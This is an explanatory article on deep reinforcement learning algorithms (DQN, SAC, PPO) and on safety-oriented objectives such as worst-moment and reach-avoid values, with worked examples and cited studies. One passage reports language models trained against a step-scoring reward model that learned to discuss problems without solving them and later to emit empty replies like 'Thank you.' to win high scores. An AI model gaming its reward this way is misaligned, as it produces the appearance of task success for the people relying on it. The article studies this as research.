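# Safety and cumulative value objectives in DQN, SAC and PPO

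## What DQN, SAC and PPO learn

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program learns to make a series of decisions by trial and error. The program, usually called the agent, acts on an environment, such as a video game or a robot's surroundings, and after each action receives a number that scores the step. Deep reinforcement learning stores what the agent has learned in neural networks. Three of its standard algorithms are the deep Q-network (DQN), from 2013, proximal policy optimization (PPO), from 2017, and soft actor-critic (SAC), from 2018. Researchers have used them to play Atari games and teach robots to walk, and have also used PPO to fine-tune large language models.

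DQN, SAC and PPO are all designed to maximise the sum of the rewards that an agent collects over time. Safety engineers often want to use the same algorithms to predict something else, such as whether a robot will hit a wall at any point in the next minute. This requires changing a few specific lines in each algorithm, so it helps to know first what those lines do in the standard versions.

### Rewards, returns and values

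The usual mathematical setting is the Markov decision process. Chen, Chi and colleagues (2026), in *Statistical Foundations of Reinforcement Learning*, define it by five parts: a set of states, a set of actions, the probabilities of moving between states under each action, a reward function and a discount factor. A state s describes the agent's current situation, such as a vehicle's position and speed. The reward r(s,a) is the score for taking action a in state s. "Markov" means that the next state depends only on the current state and action. A policy, written π, is the agent's rule for choosing actions. It may be random, for example assigning 70% probability to braking and 30% to steering in a given state.

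The discount factor γ is a number between 0 and 1 that makes later rewards count for less. The discounted total from some moment onward is the return:

G = r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + …

With γ = 0.9, a reward ten steps away counts about 35% as much as the same reward received now. The effective horizon, 1/(1 − γ), roughly measures how far ahead rewards still matter. It is 10 steps for γ = 0.9 and 100 steps for γ = 0.99.

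Because the environment and the policy can both be random, algorithms work with the expected return, which is the cumulative value. V(s) is the expected return from state s when the agent follows its policy. Q(s,a) is the expected return when the agent first takes action a, whether or not the policy would have chosen it, and follows the policy afterwards. Averaging Q(s,a) over the policy's action probabilities gives V(s). The difference Q(s,a) − V(s) is the advantage of action a, which is positive when a has a higher expected return than the policy's average in that state.

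An agent with a good Q function can act by picking the action with the highest value. An agent that has only V can rank its actions only if it also knows where each one leads. Otherwise, it needs another way to choose.

### The additive Bellman update

Computing a value by adding up whole futures would be hopeless in most problems. The Bellman update, named after the mathematician Richard Bellman, gets the same answer one step at a time. For the best possible policy it reads:

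Q(s,a) ← r(s,a) + γ × the expected value of max Q(s′,a′)

Here s′ is the next state, and the maximum is over the actions a′ available in that state. The value of an action is its immediate reward plus the discounted value of the best next action.

Suppose a delivery robot with γ = 0.9 starts in a corridor. It can stop, which earns 1 and ends the episode, or squeeze through a narrow doorway into the storeroom, which scrapes its paint and earns −1. In the storeroom it can deliver its parcel for 5 or give up for 0, and either choice ends the episode. All Q values start at zero. The first pass of the update gives 1 for stopping, −1 + 0.9 × 0 = −1 for the doorway and 5 for delivering, so stopping looks better. In the second pass, the storeroom's value is 5, so the doorway's value rises to −1 + 0.9 × 5 = 3.5 and the robot should go through. This matches the discounted return from going through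 the doorway and delivering the parcel. Each pass carries the effect of the delivery reward back one step, so a longer corridor would need more passes.

These repeated passes settle on a single answer because the update is a contraction, meaning that it brings any two tables of Q values closer together. If the largest gap between matching entries is d, it is at most γd after both tables are updated. The rewards are the same for both tables, so they cancel. Averaging over next states and taking a maximum cannot widen the gap, and multiplying by γ shrinks it. The update leaves the correct table unchanged, so each pass brings any starting guess closer to it. Chen and colleagues use this to derive an upper limit on the number of passes needed, which is the effective horizon times the natural logarithm of the starting error divided by the tolerated error. With γ = 0.99, reducing an error from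 100 to 1 takes at most about 460 passes, however many states the problem has.

Anyone who replaces the sum with another objective has to check again that the update is a contraction. Hsu, Rubies-Royo and colleagues (2021), in *Safety and Liveness Guarantees through Reach-Avoid Reinforcement Learning*, call contraction a crucial requirement for Q-learning to converge, and they show that an undiscounted update for reaching a goal without failing is not a contraction. They also interpret γ as the probability that the episode continues for another step. For sums, this gives the same formula as discounting future rewards, but the probabilistic interpretation is easier to extend to other objectives.

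Real agents rarely know the transition probabilities, so Q-learning estimates values from experience. After each observed step, it computes a target, r + γ max Q(s′,a′), and moves the old estimate part of the way towards it. This is called bootstrapping because the target contains the algorithm's current estimate.

This is safe with a table of values but may not be with a neural network, because adjusting the value of one state also shifts the values of others, and the contraction argument no longer applies. Murphy (2024), in *Reinforcement Learning*, describes the "deadly triad" of function approximation, bootstrapping and learning from data that a different policy generated. Any algorithm that combines the three can become unstable. The classic demonstration, Baird's counterexample, has seven states and a reward of zero everywhere. The approximator can represent the true value of zero exactly,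 yet its parameters still grow without limit. Many of the changes that DQN and SAC make to textbook Q-learning are there to prevent this instability.

### DQN

DQN is Q-learning with a neural network in place of the table. The network is the critic, the part of an algorithm that estimates value. DQN has no other part, so its policy follows directly from the critic's outputs. *Playing Atari with Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Mnih, Kavukcuoglu and colleagues, 2013) tested the original version on seven games. The network received the last four screen images, reduced to 84 by 84 pixels, and returned a Q value for each of a game's 4 to 18 legal actions, so a single evaluation scored every action.

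During training, the agent usually takes the action with the highest value, but with probability ε it picks one at random so that it keeps trying alternatives. Mnih and colleagues lowered ε from 1 to 0.1 over the first million frames. The agent stores the state, action, reward and next state from each step in a replay buffer. Their buffer held the most recent million frames, and each training update used 32 records drawn from it at random, so one experience could contribute to many updates. Drawing at random also makes the records in each update less alike than consecutive frames would be. It mixes data from many past versions of the policy, so the training data changes less abruptly when the policy changes, which dampens the feedback between the two.

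The loss for each record is the squared error

(y − Q(s,a))², with y = r + γ max Q⁻(s′,a′)

If the step ended the episode, y is just r. Q⁻ is the target network, a frozen copy of the critic. Without it, every update to the critic would also change the target. Implementations either refresh the copy at intervals or maintain it as a slow moving average of the critic's weights.

Taking the maximum also makes DQN tend to overestimate action values, because the highest of several noisy estimates is likely to be too high. To reduce this bias, Double DQN, now a common variant, uses the live network to choose the best next action and the target network to estimate that action's value.

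In their 2013 experiments, Mnih and colleagues replaced every positive reward with 1 and every negative reward with −1 during training, so that they could use one learning rate for all the games. They noted that the agent could then no longer tell large rewards from small ones. That was tolerable for game scores, but the same preprocessing would remove the distance information from a reward signal whose size measures the distance to an obstacle.

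### SAC

DQN has to compare all the available actions, which is easy with 18 buttons but impractical with motor torques that can take any value in a range. SAC therefore trains a second network, the actor, to propose actions. The actor takes the state and returns a probability distribution, typically a Gaussian with a learned mean and spread, from which the agent samples its action. The critic takes both the state and the action and returns a single number.

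SAC also changes what it maximises. On top of the reward, the agent earns a bonus for entropy, a measure of how random its policy is. Haarnoja, Zhou and colleagues (2018), in *Soft Actor-Critic Algorithms and Applications*, credit the bonus with better exploration and with policies that cope with disturbances. A coefficient α, the temperature, sets the exchange rate between randomness and reward. The critic's target becomes

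y = r + γ × ( min(Q₁⁻(s′,a′), Q₂⁻(s′,a′)) − α log π(a′|s′) )

where a′ is a fresh sample from the current actor at the next state. The term −α log π is the entropy bonus, and it is large when the sampled action was improbable. There are two critics, each with its own target network, and the smaller of their two estimates goes into the target to counter overestimation. Haarnoja and colleagues could train even a simulated humanoid with 21 action dimensions using one critic, but two made training much faster.

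The actor's loss is α log π(a|s) − min(Q₁(s,a), Q₂(s,a)), averaged over states from the replay buffer. To reduce it, the algorithm differentiates the critics with respect to the action and shifts the actor's output in the direction that raises their value estimate. A third loss adjusts the temperature α, raising it when the policy's average entropy falls below a chosen level and lowering it when entropy is above that level. According to the survey *Synthesis of Model Predictive Control and Reinforcement Learning* (2025), most current implementations are based on this version, with twin critics and automatic temperature adjustment.

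A SAC critic's value estimate therefore includes the discounted entropy bonuses of all later steps as well as expected reward. This hardly matters with ordinary rewards, but it matters more when the sign of the value is supposed to mean something.

Like DQN, SAC reuses past experience from a replay buffer, so it needs less new experience to learn. Haarnoja and colleagues used SAC to train a four-legged robot to walk in about two hours of real time, or 160,000 steps, with no simulation. With SAC, a robotic hand that was given a valve's position learned to turn the valve in 3 hours, compared with 7.4 hours in an earlier experiment with PPO on the same task.

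### PPO

PPO's critic receives a state and returns V(s), one number that does not depend on the action. It cannot rank actions, so the actor carries the policy and the critic serves to judge how well things went. In each round, as Schulman, Wolski and colleagues (2017), in *Proximal Policy Optimization Algorithms*, lay it out, several copies of the current actor run in parallel for a fixed number of steps. These runs are rollouts. For every step PPO computes

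δ = r + γV(s′) − V(s)

and combines the δ terms of successive steps into an estimate of the advantage, by a weighted sum known as generalised advantage estimation. Suppose that the delivery robot goes through the doorway while its half-trained critic puts the corridor at 2 and the storeroom at 4. Then δ = −1 + 0.9 × 4 − 2 = 0.6. The step went better than the critic expected, and PPO makes that action more probable.

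How much more probable is the delicate part, because PPO trains on the same batch for several epochs before discarding it. Let ρ be the action's probability under the updated actor divided by its probability under the actor that collected the data, and let A be the advantage estimate. PPO maximises the average of

min( ρA, clip(ρ, 1 − ε, 1 + ε) × A )

where clip forces ρ into the stated range and ε, unrelated to DQN's exploration rate, is typically 0.2. If A = 2 and ρ has reached 1.3, the clipped term caps the objective at 2.4, and there is nothing to gain from raising ρ further. If A = −2 at the same ρ, the minimum selects the unclipped −2.6, so the pressure to make this bad action rarer stays on. The critic trains alongside on a squared error between V(s) and a target return, and many implementations add a small entropy bonus to the actor's objective.

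Clipping greatly improved PPO's performance on seven simulated robotics tasks. Schulman and colleagues scaled the scores so that a random policy gets 0 and the best run gets 1. The average score was 0.82 with clipping at ε = 0.2, and −0.39 with neither clipping nor any other penalty on large policy changes. The second average is negative because of one task, on which the unclipped version did far worse than random.

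PPO is still widely used and still hard to tune. In *A Closed-Loop Non-Asymptotic Convergence Analysis of PPO with Learned Critics and Clipping*, Su, Liu and colleagues (2026) attribute the difficulty to a loop in which the critic's errors distort the actor's updates, each actor update changes the values the critic should predict, and both networks adapt to the same reused batch. They prove that PPO converges towards a stationary point, a policy that small changes no longer improve, provided that the critic can represent the true values, every relevant action keeps some minimum probability, and the policy stays close to the one that collected the data. The proof leaves out advantage normalisation, a routine step in PPO code. PPO with neural networks still has no such guarantee without these restrictions.

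### Value-based and off-policy are separate properties

DQN is value-based, which means that its policy comes directly from its value estimates, without an actor. It is also off-policy, a separate property that means it can learn from actions chosen by other policies, including older versions of its own.

DQN is value-based and off-policy. SAC is also off-policy but has an actor. It can learn from old records because its target uses only the stored reward and next state, and the current actor chooses the next action. PPO has an actor and is on-policy, since its advantage estimates describe the policy that produced the rollouts and become less accurate as the policy changes. SARSA, an older algorithm that Murphy also covers, is value-based and on-policy.

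| | DQN | SAC | PPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Critic receives | State | State and action | State |
| Critic returns | One Q value per discrete action | One Q value from each of two networks | One V value |
| Choice of action in training | Highest Q value, sometimes random | Sample from the actor | Sample from the actor |
| Training data | Replay buffer | Replay buffer | Fresh rollouts, reused for a few epochs |
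| Learning | Off-policy | Off-policy | On-policy |

The number of losses affected by a change of objective depends on whether the algorithm has an actor. Whether it is off-policy determines what each stored record must contain.

The standard versions of DQN, SAC and PPO share an objective that assumes rewards add up. DQN and SAC add the reward to a discounted estimate of everything that follows. PPO does the same inside δ and then sums the δ terms along the rollout. In the delivery example, this addition lets the 5 for the parcel offset the −1 for the scraped doorway, and it would work the same way if the −1 stood for an injury. A larger network or a better learning rate would only make the agent estimate that trade-off more accurately.

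## Choosing between a sum, a worst moment and a final outcome

Suppose a drone flies for four steps and at each one records its distance in metres from a no-fly zone, with a negative number meaning it is inside. It records 5, 5, −1 and 5 on route A, and 1, 1, 1 and 1 on route B. Route A has the higher undiscounted sum, 14 against 4, and discounting does not change that ranking (with γ = 0.9, the sums are about 12.3 and 3.4). Route A also has the higher final value, 5 against 1. But route B has the better worst moment, 1 against −1, and is the only route that stays out of the zone.

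A drone that learned to maximise the sum of these readings would choose route A, so the engineer has to decide what to score before choosing a training method.

### The formulas

In the table below, r is a reward and T is the last step. The safety margin g(s) is positive when state s is allowed and negative when it counts as a failure. The target margin l(s) is positive inside the goal region and negative outside it.

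| Objective | Formula | Question | Suitable tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Discounted sum | r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + … | How much did the agent collect in total? | Game scores, fuel use, distance covered |
| Minimum over time | min over t of g(sₜ) | Did it ever fail, or how close did it come? | Collision avoidance, the slowest link in a network route |
| Maximum over time | max over t of l(sₜ) | Did it ever reach the goal? | Reaching a place once, finding the best molecule in a search |
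| Reach-avoid | max over t of min( l(sₜ), min over k ≤ t of g(sₖ) ) | Did it reach the goal without failing first? | Landing, parking, delivery |
| Terminal payoff | l(s_T) | Where did it end up? | A rendezvous at a set time, winning a game |

*Extending and Unifying the Fundamental Tasks of Hamilton-Jacobi Reachability Analysis* (Hirsch, Sharpless and colleagues, 2026) defines all of these except the sum. Hamilton-Jacobi reachability is a branch of control theory for computing which states a controller can reach or avoid. In the paper's formulas, the score is positive exactly when the trajectory completes the task. Hsu and colleagues use the opposite sign for reach-avoid, so converting their formulas requires flipping the signs of g, l and the value, and swapping minimums and maximums.

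For each time t, the reach-avoid formula takes the smaller of the target margin at t and the lowest safety margin up to t. The score is the largest of these values over all t. Suppose that the drone enters its landing area only at the last step, where l = 2, and that l = −3 before that. Route A scores min(2, −1) = −1 and route B scores min(2, 1) = 1. If the drone on route A had instead reached the landing area at the second step, it would have scored min(2, 5) = 2, even though it enters the no-fly zone one step later, because failures after arrival do not count. The formula therefore suits only tasks that end when the goal is reached. Hirsch and colleagues also define a constrained terminal task, which scores the smaller of l(s_T) and the lowest safety margin in the whole episode.

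Hsu and colleagues give two reasons why it is not enough to work out separately where the drone can reach the goal and where it can stay safe. In some states the drone can do either but not both, because the two aims need different controls. In others it cannot stay safe forever but can reach the goal before it fails.

Hirsch and colleagues point out that reach-avoid cannot express the terminal task or the pure avoidance task. They propose a more general version in which the agent succeeds if it reaches the target before a deadline or is in an acceptable state at the deadline, provided that it has not failed by then. For example, a drone could succeed by landing or by still being safely in the air when time runs out.

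### How the objective changes behaviour

*Recursive Reward Aggregation* (Tang, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) keeps the rewards fixed and changes only how the algorithm combines them. It uses summaries that can be computed one reward at a time, working back from the end of the sequence. Each step computes r + γ × (the result so far) for a discounted sum, or min(r, the result so far) for a minimum. A mean needs two stored numbers, a total and a count. A median can't be computed exactly from a fixed number of stored values, so the method doesn't cover it.

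Tang and colleagues put these updates into Q-learning, PPO and TD3, an actor-critic algorithm that resembles SAC but has a deterministic actor. They tested TD3 on tasks including Lunar Lander, in which a simulated spacecraft must settle on a pad. The lander learned a smooth, economical descent when trained on the sum of its rewards. When trained on the maximum, it thrust hard to get single large rewards and often landed badly. When trained on the minimum, it came down cautiously. Subtracting the variance of the rewards from the sum made the lander stay in the air until the episode ended, because landing and crashing both produce large rewards, which a variance penalty discourages. The way rewards are combined can therefore lead to unintended behavior, as poorly chosen rewards can.

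The choice between a sum and a minimum can also determine whether training works. In *Stop Summation*, Cheng, Qiao and colleagues (2025) trained language models on mathematics problems with a process reward model, a network that scores each step of a written solution. When they trained on the sum of the scores, performance collapsed at about training step 25, and by step 80 the average on five benchmarks was around 30, below the starting model's 39.5. The reward model gave high scores to steps that discussed the problem, so the language model learned to discuss problems without solving them. When they trained on the minimum score, where extra good steps cannot make up for a wrong one, training stayed stable for over 200 steps and the average reached 49.3.

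The minimum delayed this kind of exploitation but did not prevent it. At about training step 270, the model began to give empty or irrelevant replies, such as "Thank you.", which the scorer rated highly. Cheng and colleagues attribute this to the scorer, which could not detect that nothing would follow. But a minimum also encourages inaction, because a solution with no steps contains no bad step. Similarly, Hsu and colleagues note that a robot can usually stay safe by never moving. This is a good reason to pair a worst-moment objective with a goal.

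### When the current state is not enough

In a deterministic environment, an agent that maximises its worst moment can ignore the past. If h is the lowest margin so far and M is the lowest still to come, the trajectory's score is min(h, M), and raising M never lowers that score. When M is random, the agent has to weigh the possible values of M, and the right choice can depend on h.

*Tackling Decision Processes with Non-Cumulative Objectives using Reinforcement Learning* (Nägele, Olle and colleagues, 2024) shows this with a two-step problem. The first signal is 1 or −1 with equal probability. The agent then chooses between a safe action, which gives a second signal of 0, and a gamble, which gives 1 with probability 0.9 and −2 with probability 0.1. The agent's score is the lower of the two signals.

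- After a 1, gambling is better. It scores 0.9 × 1 + 0.1 × (−2) = 0.7 on average, against 0 for the safe action.
- After a −1, the safe action is better. It leaves the score at −1, while the gamble lowers it to −1.1 on average.

An agent that remembers the first signal can average −0.15. Without that memory, the best possible average is −0.2, from always gambling. An earlier method that Nägele and colleagues tested always played safe and averaged −0.5. It valued the gamble at −0.2, which is the gamble's value if the end of the episode counts as a signal of 0, because that would remove the possible gain.

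Averaging can also cause errors in the critic. Suppose the margin is 1 now and will next be 3 or −1 with equal probability. The lower of the current and next margins is then 1 or −1, so the expected minimum is 0. The expected next margin is 1, so a critic that takes the minimum of the current margin and this average returns 1, even though half of the runs fail. The minimum of expectations is never below the expected minimum, so this error can only make a situation look safer than it is.

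For a maximum, the error goes the other way and can also lead to the wrong choice of policy. In an example from *To the Max* (Veviurko, Böhmer and de Weerdt, 2024), the agent first receives a reward of 6. One policy then yields 12 or 0 with equal probability, and another yields 9 or 7. The expected maximum is 9 for the first policy and 8 for the second. If the critic averages the second reward before taking the maximum, its estimates are 6 and 8, which makes the wrong policy look better. *Maximum Reward Formulation In Reinforcement Learning* (2020) introduced an update of this type, which replaces the plus sign in the Bellman update with a maximum. The update converges to a single answer, but that answer can be wrong in random environments.

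Hirsch and colleagues avoid averaging by computing values against the worst possible disturbance. This works if an engineer can bound the disturbances, but it may be too cautious if the worst case is very unlikely.

### Turning a minimum into a sum

The remedy for random environments is state augmentation, which here means adding the worst signal so far to what the policy and critic observe. Nägele and colleagues combine this with a new reward that pays out only the changes in the running minimum. If x is the latest signal and h is the lowest earlier one, the rule is:

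payout = min(0, x − h), then h ← min(h, x)

The first payout is simply the first signal. On route A this gives:

| Step | Signal x | Lowest earlier signal h | Payout | New minimum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5 | none | 5 | 5 |
| 2 | 5 | 5 | 0 | 5 |
| 3 | −1 | 5 | −6 | −1 |
| 4 | 5 | −1 | 0 | −1 |

The adapted rewards add up to −1, the value at the worst moment on the route. On route B they are 1, 0, 0 and 0, which add up to 1. This works for any trajectory because each adapted reward is the new minimum minus the old one, so the intermediate values cancel. Nägele and colleagues prove that the expected total equals the expected minimum for every policy that takes the augmented state as input, even in a random environment. DQN, SAC or PPO can therefore train on the adapted rewards with no change except a larger input. The same method works for maxima, products and means.

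The match is exact only without discounting. If a library applies a discount factor of γ = 0.9 to route A's rewards, the total becomes 5 − 0.81 × 6 = 0.14, which is positive even though the drone entered the zone. Safely discounting a worst moment requires a different update.

The critic's output also changes meaning. After the first step, every reward is zero or negative, so the critic predicts how much further the running minimum will fall. Adding h to this prediction gives the expected worst moment of the whole trajectory. If the environment is random, that average can be positive even though some trajectories fail.

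Veviurko and colleagues also extend the state, but they change the update instead of the rewards. Their critic receives the state and y, the best reward so far, and predicts the larger of y and the best discounted reward still to come. The prediction already includes past rewards, so nothing needs to be added afterwards. Their rewards are never negative, so setting y = 0 gives the expected maximum from that state onward. After each step y becomes max(r, y)/γ. Discounting makes later rewards count for less, so dividing by γ raises the value they must exceed. With γ = 0.99, y grows to about 2.7 times its value over 100 steps if no reward exceeds it, so its scale is worth checking before using it as a network input. Veviurko and colleagues prove that their update is a contraction. Nägele and colleagues regard the two methods as effectively equivalent for maxima, so the choice is mostly between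 changing the rewards and changing the algorithm.

Veviurko and colleagues trained TD3 to control simulated robot arms that had to push or slide a puck to a target. It learned both tasks when maximising the highest reward and neither when maximising the sum of rewards. In a maze that sometimes replaced the agent's move with a random one, TD3 with the extended state solved the task, while a version without y was highly inconsistent. Nägele and colleagues trained PPO on Lunar Lander. Penalising the highest speed in the episode gave a consistently better trade-off between reward and top speed than penalising the sum of squared speeds.

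Training an agent on the exact final measure does not guarantee better results on new data. Nägele and colleagues also trained agents to invest for the best Sharpe ratio, which is the average return divided by its standard deviation. Their exact objective beat an additive approximation in the training years, by 13.3 to 10.5, but made no real difference in the test years. Tang and colleagues later reported a test ratio of 1.12 for their recursive update and 0.48 for Nägele's method. The standard deviations across five runs were 0.92 and 0.79, too large for the results to show that one method is better.

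An engineer can instead give the whole minimum as a reward at the final step, which on route A means rewards of 0, 0, 0 and −1. *Scalable Deep Reinforcement Learning for Routing and Spectrum Access in Physical Layer* (2020) considers this for network routes, whose speed depends on their slowest link, but rejects it because the agent would be unable to interpret such rewards during training. Cheng and colleagues give nearly all the weight to the worst step, which on route A would give roughly 0, 0, −1 and 0. The program can compute these rewards only after the episode ends, when it knows which step was the worst. Nägele's rewards are available immediately, but they can also be sparse. In optimisation problems with many hundreds of steps, Nägele and colleagues saw slow early learning with the equivalent rewards for a maximum, perhaps because the agent received zero for almost the entire episode.

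The same method works for safety costs. *State-wise Constrained Policy Optimization* (Zhao, Chen and colleagues, 2023) stores the highest cost so far, adds up its increases and limits the expected total, which equals the expected highest cost. In a four-step episode, a limit of 4 on the summed costs would allow one step to cost 4, but a limit of 1 on the highest cost would not. Individual episodes can still exceed the limit when the average is below it, so *Absolute State-wise Constrained Policy Optimization* (2024) aims to keep the highest cost within its limit with high probability.

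Sometimes a single bit is enough to track whether the agent has stayed safe. *Solving Minimum-Cost Reach Avoid using Reinforcement Learning* (2024) adds a flag that switches to 1 once the agent has entered a forbidden state. This turns a reach-avoid problem into a plain reaching problem, in which the agent must reach the goal with the flag still at 0.

### When to keep the sum

The ordinary sum has the best-tested software and theory, and it is also the right measure for many tasks. A delivery company may accept a few extra minutes to save fuel, and a sum can express that trade-off. A minimum depends only on the worst step, so it gives 1, 1, 1, 1 the same score as 1, 100, 100, 100 and does not distinguish one violation from a thousand equally bad ones.

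A sum also needs less information than a minimum. It can be computed from a record of whether a collision occurred, whereas a useful minimum needs a margin that shows how close the agent came to one. With several hazards, the margins have to be on comparable scales, or a few degrees of tilt could hide a dangerously small clearance.

A sum can represent some safety goals exactly. *Physics-informed Reinforcement Learning for Stochastic Reach-Avoid Analysis* (Hoshino and Nakahira, 2026) adds the remaining time to the state and makes the target and the forbidden region absorbing, so the agent cannot leave either once it has entered. With suitable rewards, the expected sum is then the probability of reaching the target before failing, and standard actor-critic methods can maximise it.

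The main case against the sum is that it usually enforces safety through a penalty whose size someone has to guess. Suppose the engineer replaces the −1 on route A with a penalty of p. Route A then totals 15 − p, so p must be more than 11 for route B, which totals 4, to score higher. Adding three steps of 5 to route A and three steps of 1 to route B raises that threshold to 23. The threshold rises because the agent can now collect more reward on route A, even though entering the zone is no more dangerous than before.

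*Position* (2025), a paper on penalties in deep learning, argues that a penalty coefficient sets a trade-off between terms rather than the level of safety the engineer requires. The coefficient has no meaning by itself because it depends on the units and sizes of the other terms. Finding a good one often takes repeated full training runs, and a bad one makes the algorithm solve the wrong problem. *Stochastic Minimum-Cost Reach-Avoid Reinforcement Learning* (Pan, Wu and colleagues, 2026) raises the same objection to combining goal rewards and costs in one total. It adds that the total is hard to interpret because it doesn't show whether the agent is likely to succeed or merely incurs low costs.

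A worst-moment or reach-avoid objective is the more direct choice for a requirement that must hold at every step, if a good margin is available. The sum is usually better for wear, fuel and time. Combining both in one objective means guessing at a weight again. In the Lunar Lander test, Nägele and colleagues still had to multiply the highest speed by a coefficient before subtracting it from the reward, and they trained separate agents with a range of coefficients to compare the trade-offs.

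## Making a worst-moment objective trainable

Rewriting a minimum as a sum of adapted rewards gives the right answer only without discounting. The alternative is to keep the margins as they are and change the Bellman update.

The lowest margin on a drone's flight is the smaller of two numbers: the margin now and the lowest margin from the next state onward. The drone's actions can affect only the second number, so the best policy makes that one as large as possible. In a deterministic environment this gives a one-step rule for the safety value:

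V(s) ← min( g(s), max V(s′) )

The maximum is over the available actions, and s′ is the state each action leads to. A positive V(s) means the drone can stay out of the no-fly zone forever. A negative V(s) means it will enter the zone whatever it does.

### Why the plain update gets stuck

The additive update multiplies the next state's value by γ, which shrinks any error in it. The safety update has no such factor. Suppose a drone can only hover in one state, where the margin is 1. Its safety value is 1, and the update is V ← min(1, V). Every number up to 1 satisfies V = min(1, V), so a starting guess of 0 stays at 0 and a guess of −5 stays at −5. The gap between the two guesses is still 5 after every pass, so the update is not a contraction.

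An initial guess that is too high does no harm, because the first pass caps it at the margin. If a table of values starts at the margin g, n passes give the highest worst-moment margin the drone can achieve over the next n steps, and the values fall towards the correct ones as n grows.

The wrong solutions are all too low. For any solution V, the minimum keeps V(s) at or below both g(s) and the value of the state that the best action leads to. If the drone always takes that action, the values never fall along its path, so the margin at every step is at least the V(s) of the first state. The true worst-moment value of that state is therefore at least V(s), which means a wrong solution can label safe states unsafe but not the reverse.

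This helps little when training a neural network. The critic learns from its own estimates, so an estimate that is too low can sustain itself around any loop of states, and the region the critic labels safe can shrink to nothing.

### Adding a chance that the episode ends

Fisac, Lugovoy and colleagues (2019), in *Bridging hamilton-jacobi safety analysis and reinforcement learning*, solved this problem by mixing in the current margin:

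V(s) ← (1 − γ) g(s) + γ min( g(s), max V(s′) )

γ is the probability that the episode continues, as Hsu and colleagues interpret it. With probability 1 − γ, the episode ends immediately and g(s) is the only margin that counts. Otherwise, the plain safety update applies.

The contraction proof for the additive update also works for this one, with one new step to handle the minimum. The term (1 − γ) g(s) is the same for any two value estimates, so it cancels as the reward did. Taking the minimum of each estimate's next-state value and the same g(s) cannot widen the gap between the two estimates, and multiplying by γ shrinks it.

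For the hovering drone with γ = 0.9, a starting guess of 0 now rises to 0.1, 0.19, 0.271 and so on towards 1.

The discounted form came from control theory, where the same research group had already used it to compute safe sets. *A Minimum Discounted Reward Hamilton-Jacobi Formulation for Computing Reachable Sets* (Akametalu, Ghosh and colleagues, 2024) gives a related version whose numerical approximation is also the unique fixed point of a contraction. Fisac and colleagues added the link to reinforcement learning. They checked the safe sets from Q-learning against analytic and numerical solutions, then trained on simulated systems with up to 18 state dimensions, using both value learning and policy gradients. According to Hsu and colleagues, standard grid methods are limited to about five dimensions because the number of grid cells grows exponentially with dimension. At 100 points per dimension,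 a five-dimensional grid already has 10 billion cells.

### What the discount does to the sign

A chain of three states shows the drawback of this repair. The states have margins of 1.0, 0.5 and −0.2. Each state leads to the next, and the last is absorbing, so the end of the episode needs no special target. Failure is certain, which makes the true safety value of every state −0.2.

With γ = 0.9, the last state's value is −0.2. The second state's is 0.1 × 0.5 + 0.9 × (−0.2) = −0.13, and the first state's is 0.1 × 1.0 + 0.9 × (−0.13) = −0.017. The sign is correct, but only just. With γ = 0.8 it is wrong:

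| γ | First state (g = 1.0) | Second state (g = 0.5) | Last state (g = −0.2) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.8 | 0.152 | −0.06 | −0.2 |
| 0.9 | −0.017 | −0.13 | −0.2 |
| 0.99 | −0.181 | −0.193 | −0.2 |

The first state's value changes sign at a γ of about 0.89. Below that, the good margin at the start outweighs a failure two steps away, much as the parcel reward outweighed the scraped paint in the sum.

Mixing in the current margin can only raise the value, because the current margin is never lower than the worst margin from now on. If the values are exact, a negative value therefore proves that the state is unsafe, whatever γ is, but a positive value does not prove that it is safe.

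How early the critic detects a failure depends on the size of the margin inside the failure region, even though the sign of the true value does not. Suppose the margin stays at m until an unavoidable failure, where it drops to −d for good. The value k steps before the failure is m − (m + d)γᵏ, which is negative only if k is less than about ln(1 + d/m) times the effective horizon. With m = 1, d = 0.2 and γ = 0.99, the effective horizon is 100 steps, but the critic's value turns negative only 18 steps before the failure. If the failure margin is −1 instead, the value turns negative 68 steps before.

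Requiring a value above some positive threshold helps only partly, because the value approaches m as the failure gets further away. The problem is worst for systems whose failure becomes unavoidable long before it happens, such as a heavy ship that turns slowly. A small robot that can stop within a few steps is much less affected.

### Raising γ during training

A γ very close to 1 fixes the sign but slows learning. The earlier limit on reducing an error from 100 to 1 also applies here. It is about 460 passes at γ = 0.99 and about 46,000 at γ = 0.9999. When Hsu and colleagues started γ at a high value such as 0.99, convergence became extremely slow and their double DQN could not learn the value function well.

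They therefore raised γ in stages in several experiments. They started it at 0.8 and halved its distance from 1 after every 5% of the training run, giving 0.9, 0.95, 0.975 and so on up to a cap of 0.999999. Early in training the values stay close to the immediate margins, which are easy to learn, and each stage starts from the previous stage's solution. In three of their four environments they also trained the network to output the immediate margins before reinforcement learning began. The schedule is not always necessary, since they kept γ fixed at 0.9999 in one comparison on a simple two-dimensional problem.

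A safety-only critic is also most optimistic in the early stages. As the chain shows, this makes a critic saved at γ = 0.8 a poor choice for filtering actions, even if its training error is low.

### Reaching a goal without failing first

Hsu and colleagues extended the method to reach-avoid problems. With positive numbers meaning safe or successful, their update is:

V(s) ← (1 − γ) min( l(s), g(s) ) + γ min( g(s), max( l(s), max V(s′) ) )

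The inner maximum takes the larger of the current target margin and the value of continuing. The outer minimum caps the result at the current safety margin. If the episode ends immediately, the score is the smaller of the two current margins. The contraction proof is the same as before, because taking a maximum with l(s) cannot widen the gap between two value estimates either.

The Q-learning rule printed with the paper's convergence result takes a maximum over next actions where it should take a minimum, because lower values are better in the paper's original signs. The discounted equation correctly uses the minimum, so it is the one to implement.

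Discounting errs on the cautious side in a reach-avoid problem. Ending the episode early leaves out some of the future, which may include the arrival at the goal, so the state looks worse. In a pure safety problem, the omitted future may instead include the failure, which makes the state look better.

Consider a chain in which the safety margin is always 1 and the target margins are −1, −0.5 and 0.4, with the last state absorbing. The true value of the first state is 0.4. The update gives 0.179 at γ = 0.9 and −0.024 at γ = 0.8. The negative value is wrong because the goal is reachable, but this error would only stop the agent from attempting to reach it.

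Hsu and colleagues prove that this holds in general. The set of states with a positive value at one γ lies inside the set for any higher γ, and all of these sets lie inside the true set. Under mild conditions, the sets approach the true set as γ approaches 1.

The proof covers exact values, but a neural network's estimates can still be too optimistic or too pessimistic. On Lunar Lander, approximation error reintroduced the optimism that the update had removed. After 5 million gradient updates, the rate of false successes, in which the critic predicted a safe arrival but the trained policy did not achieve one, was 20%. The false-failure rate was 4%.

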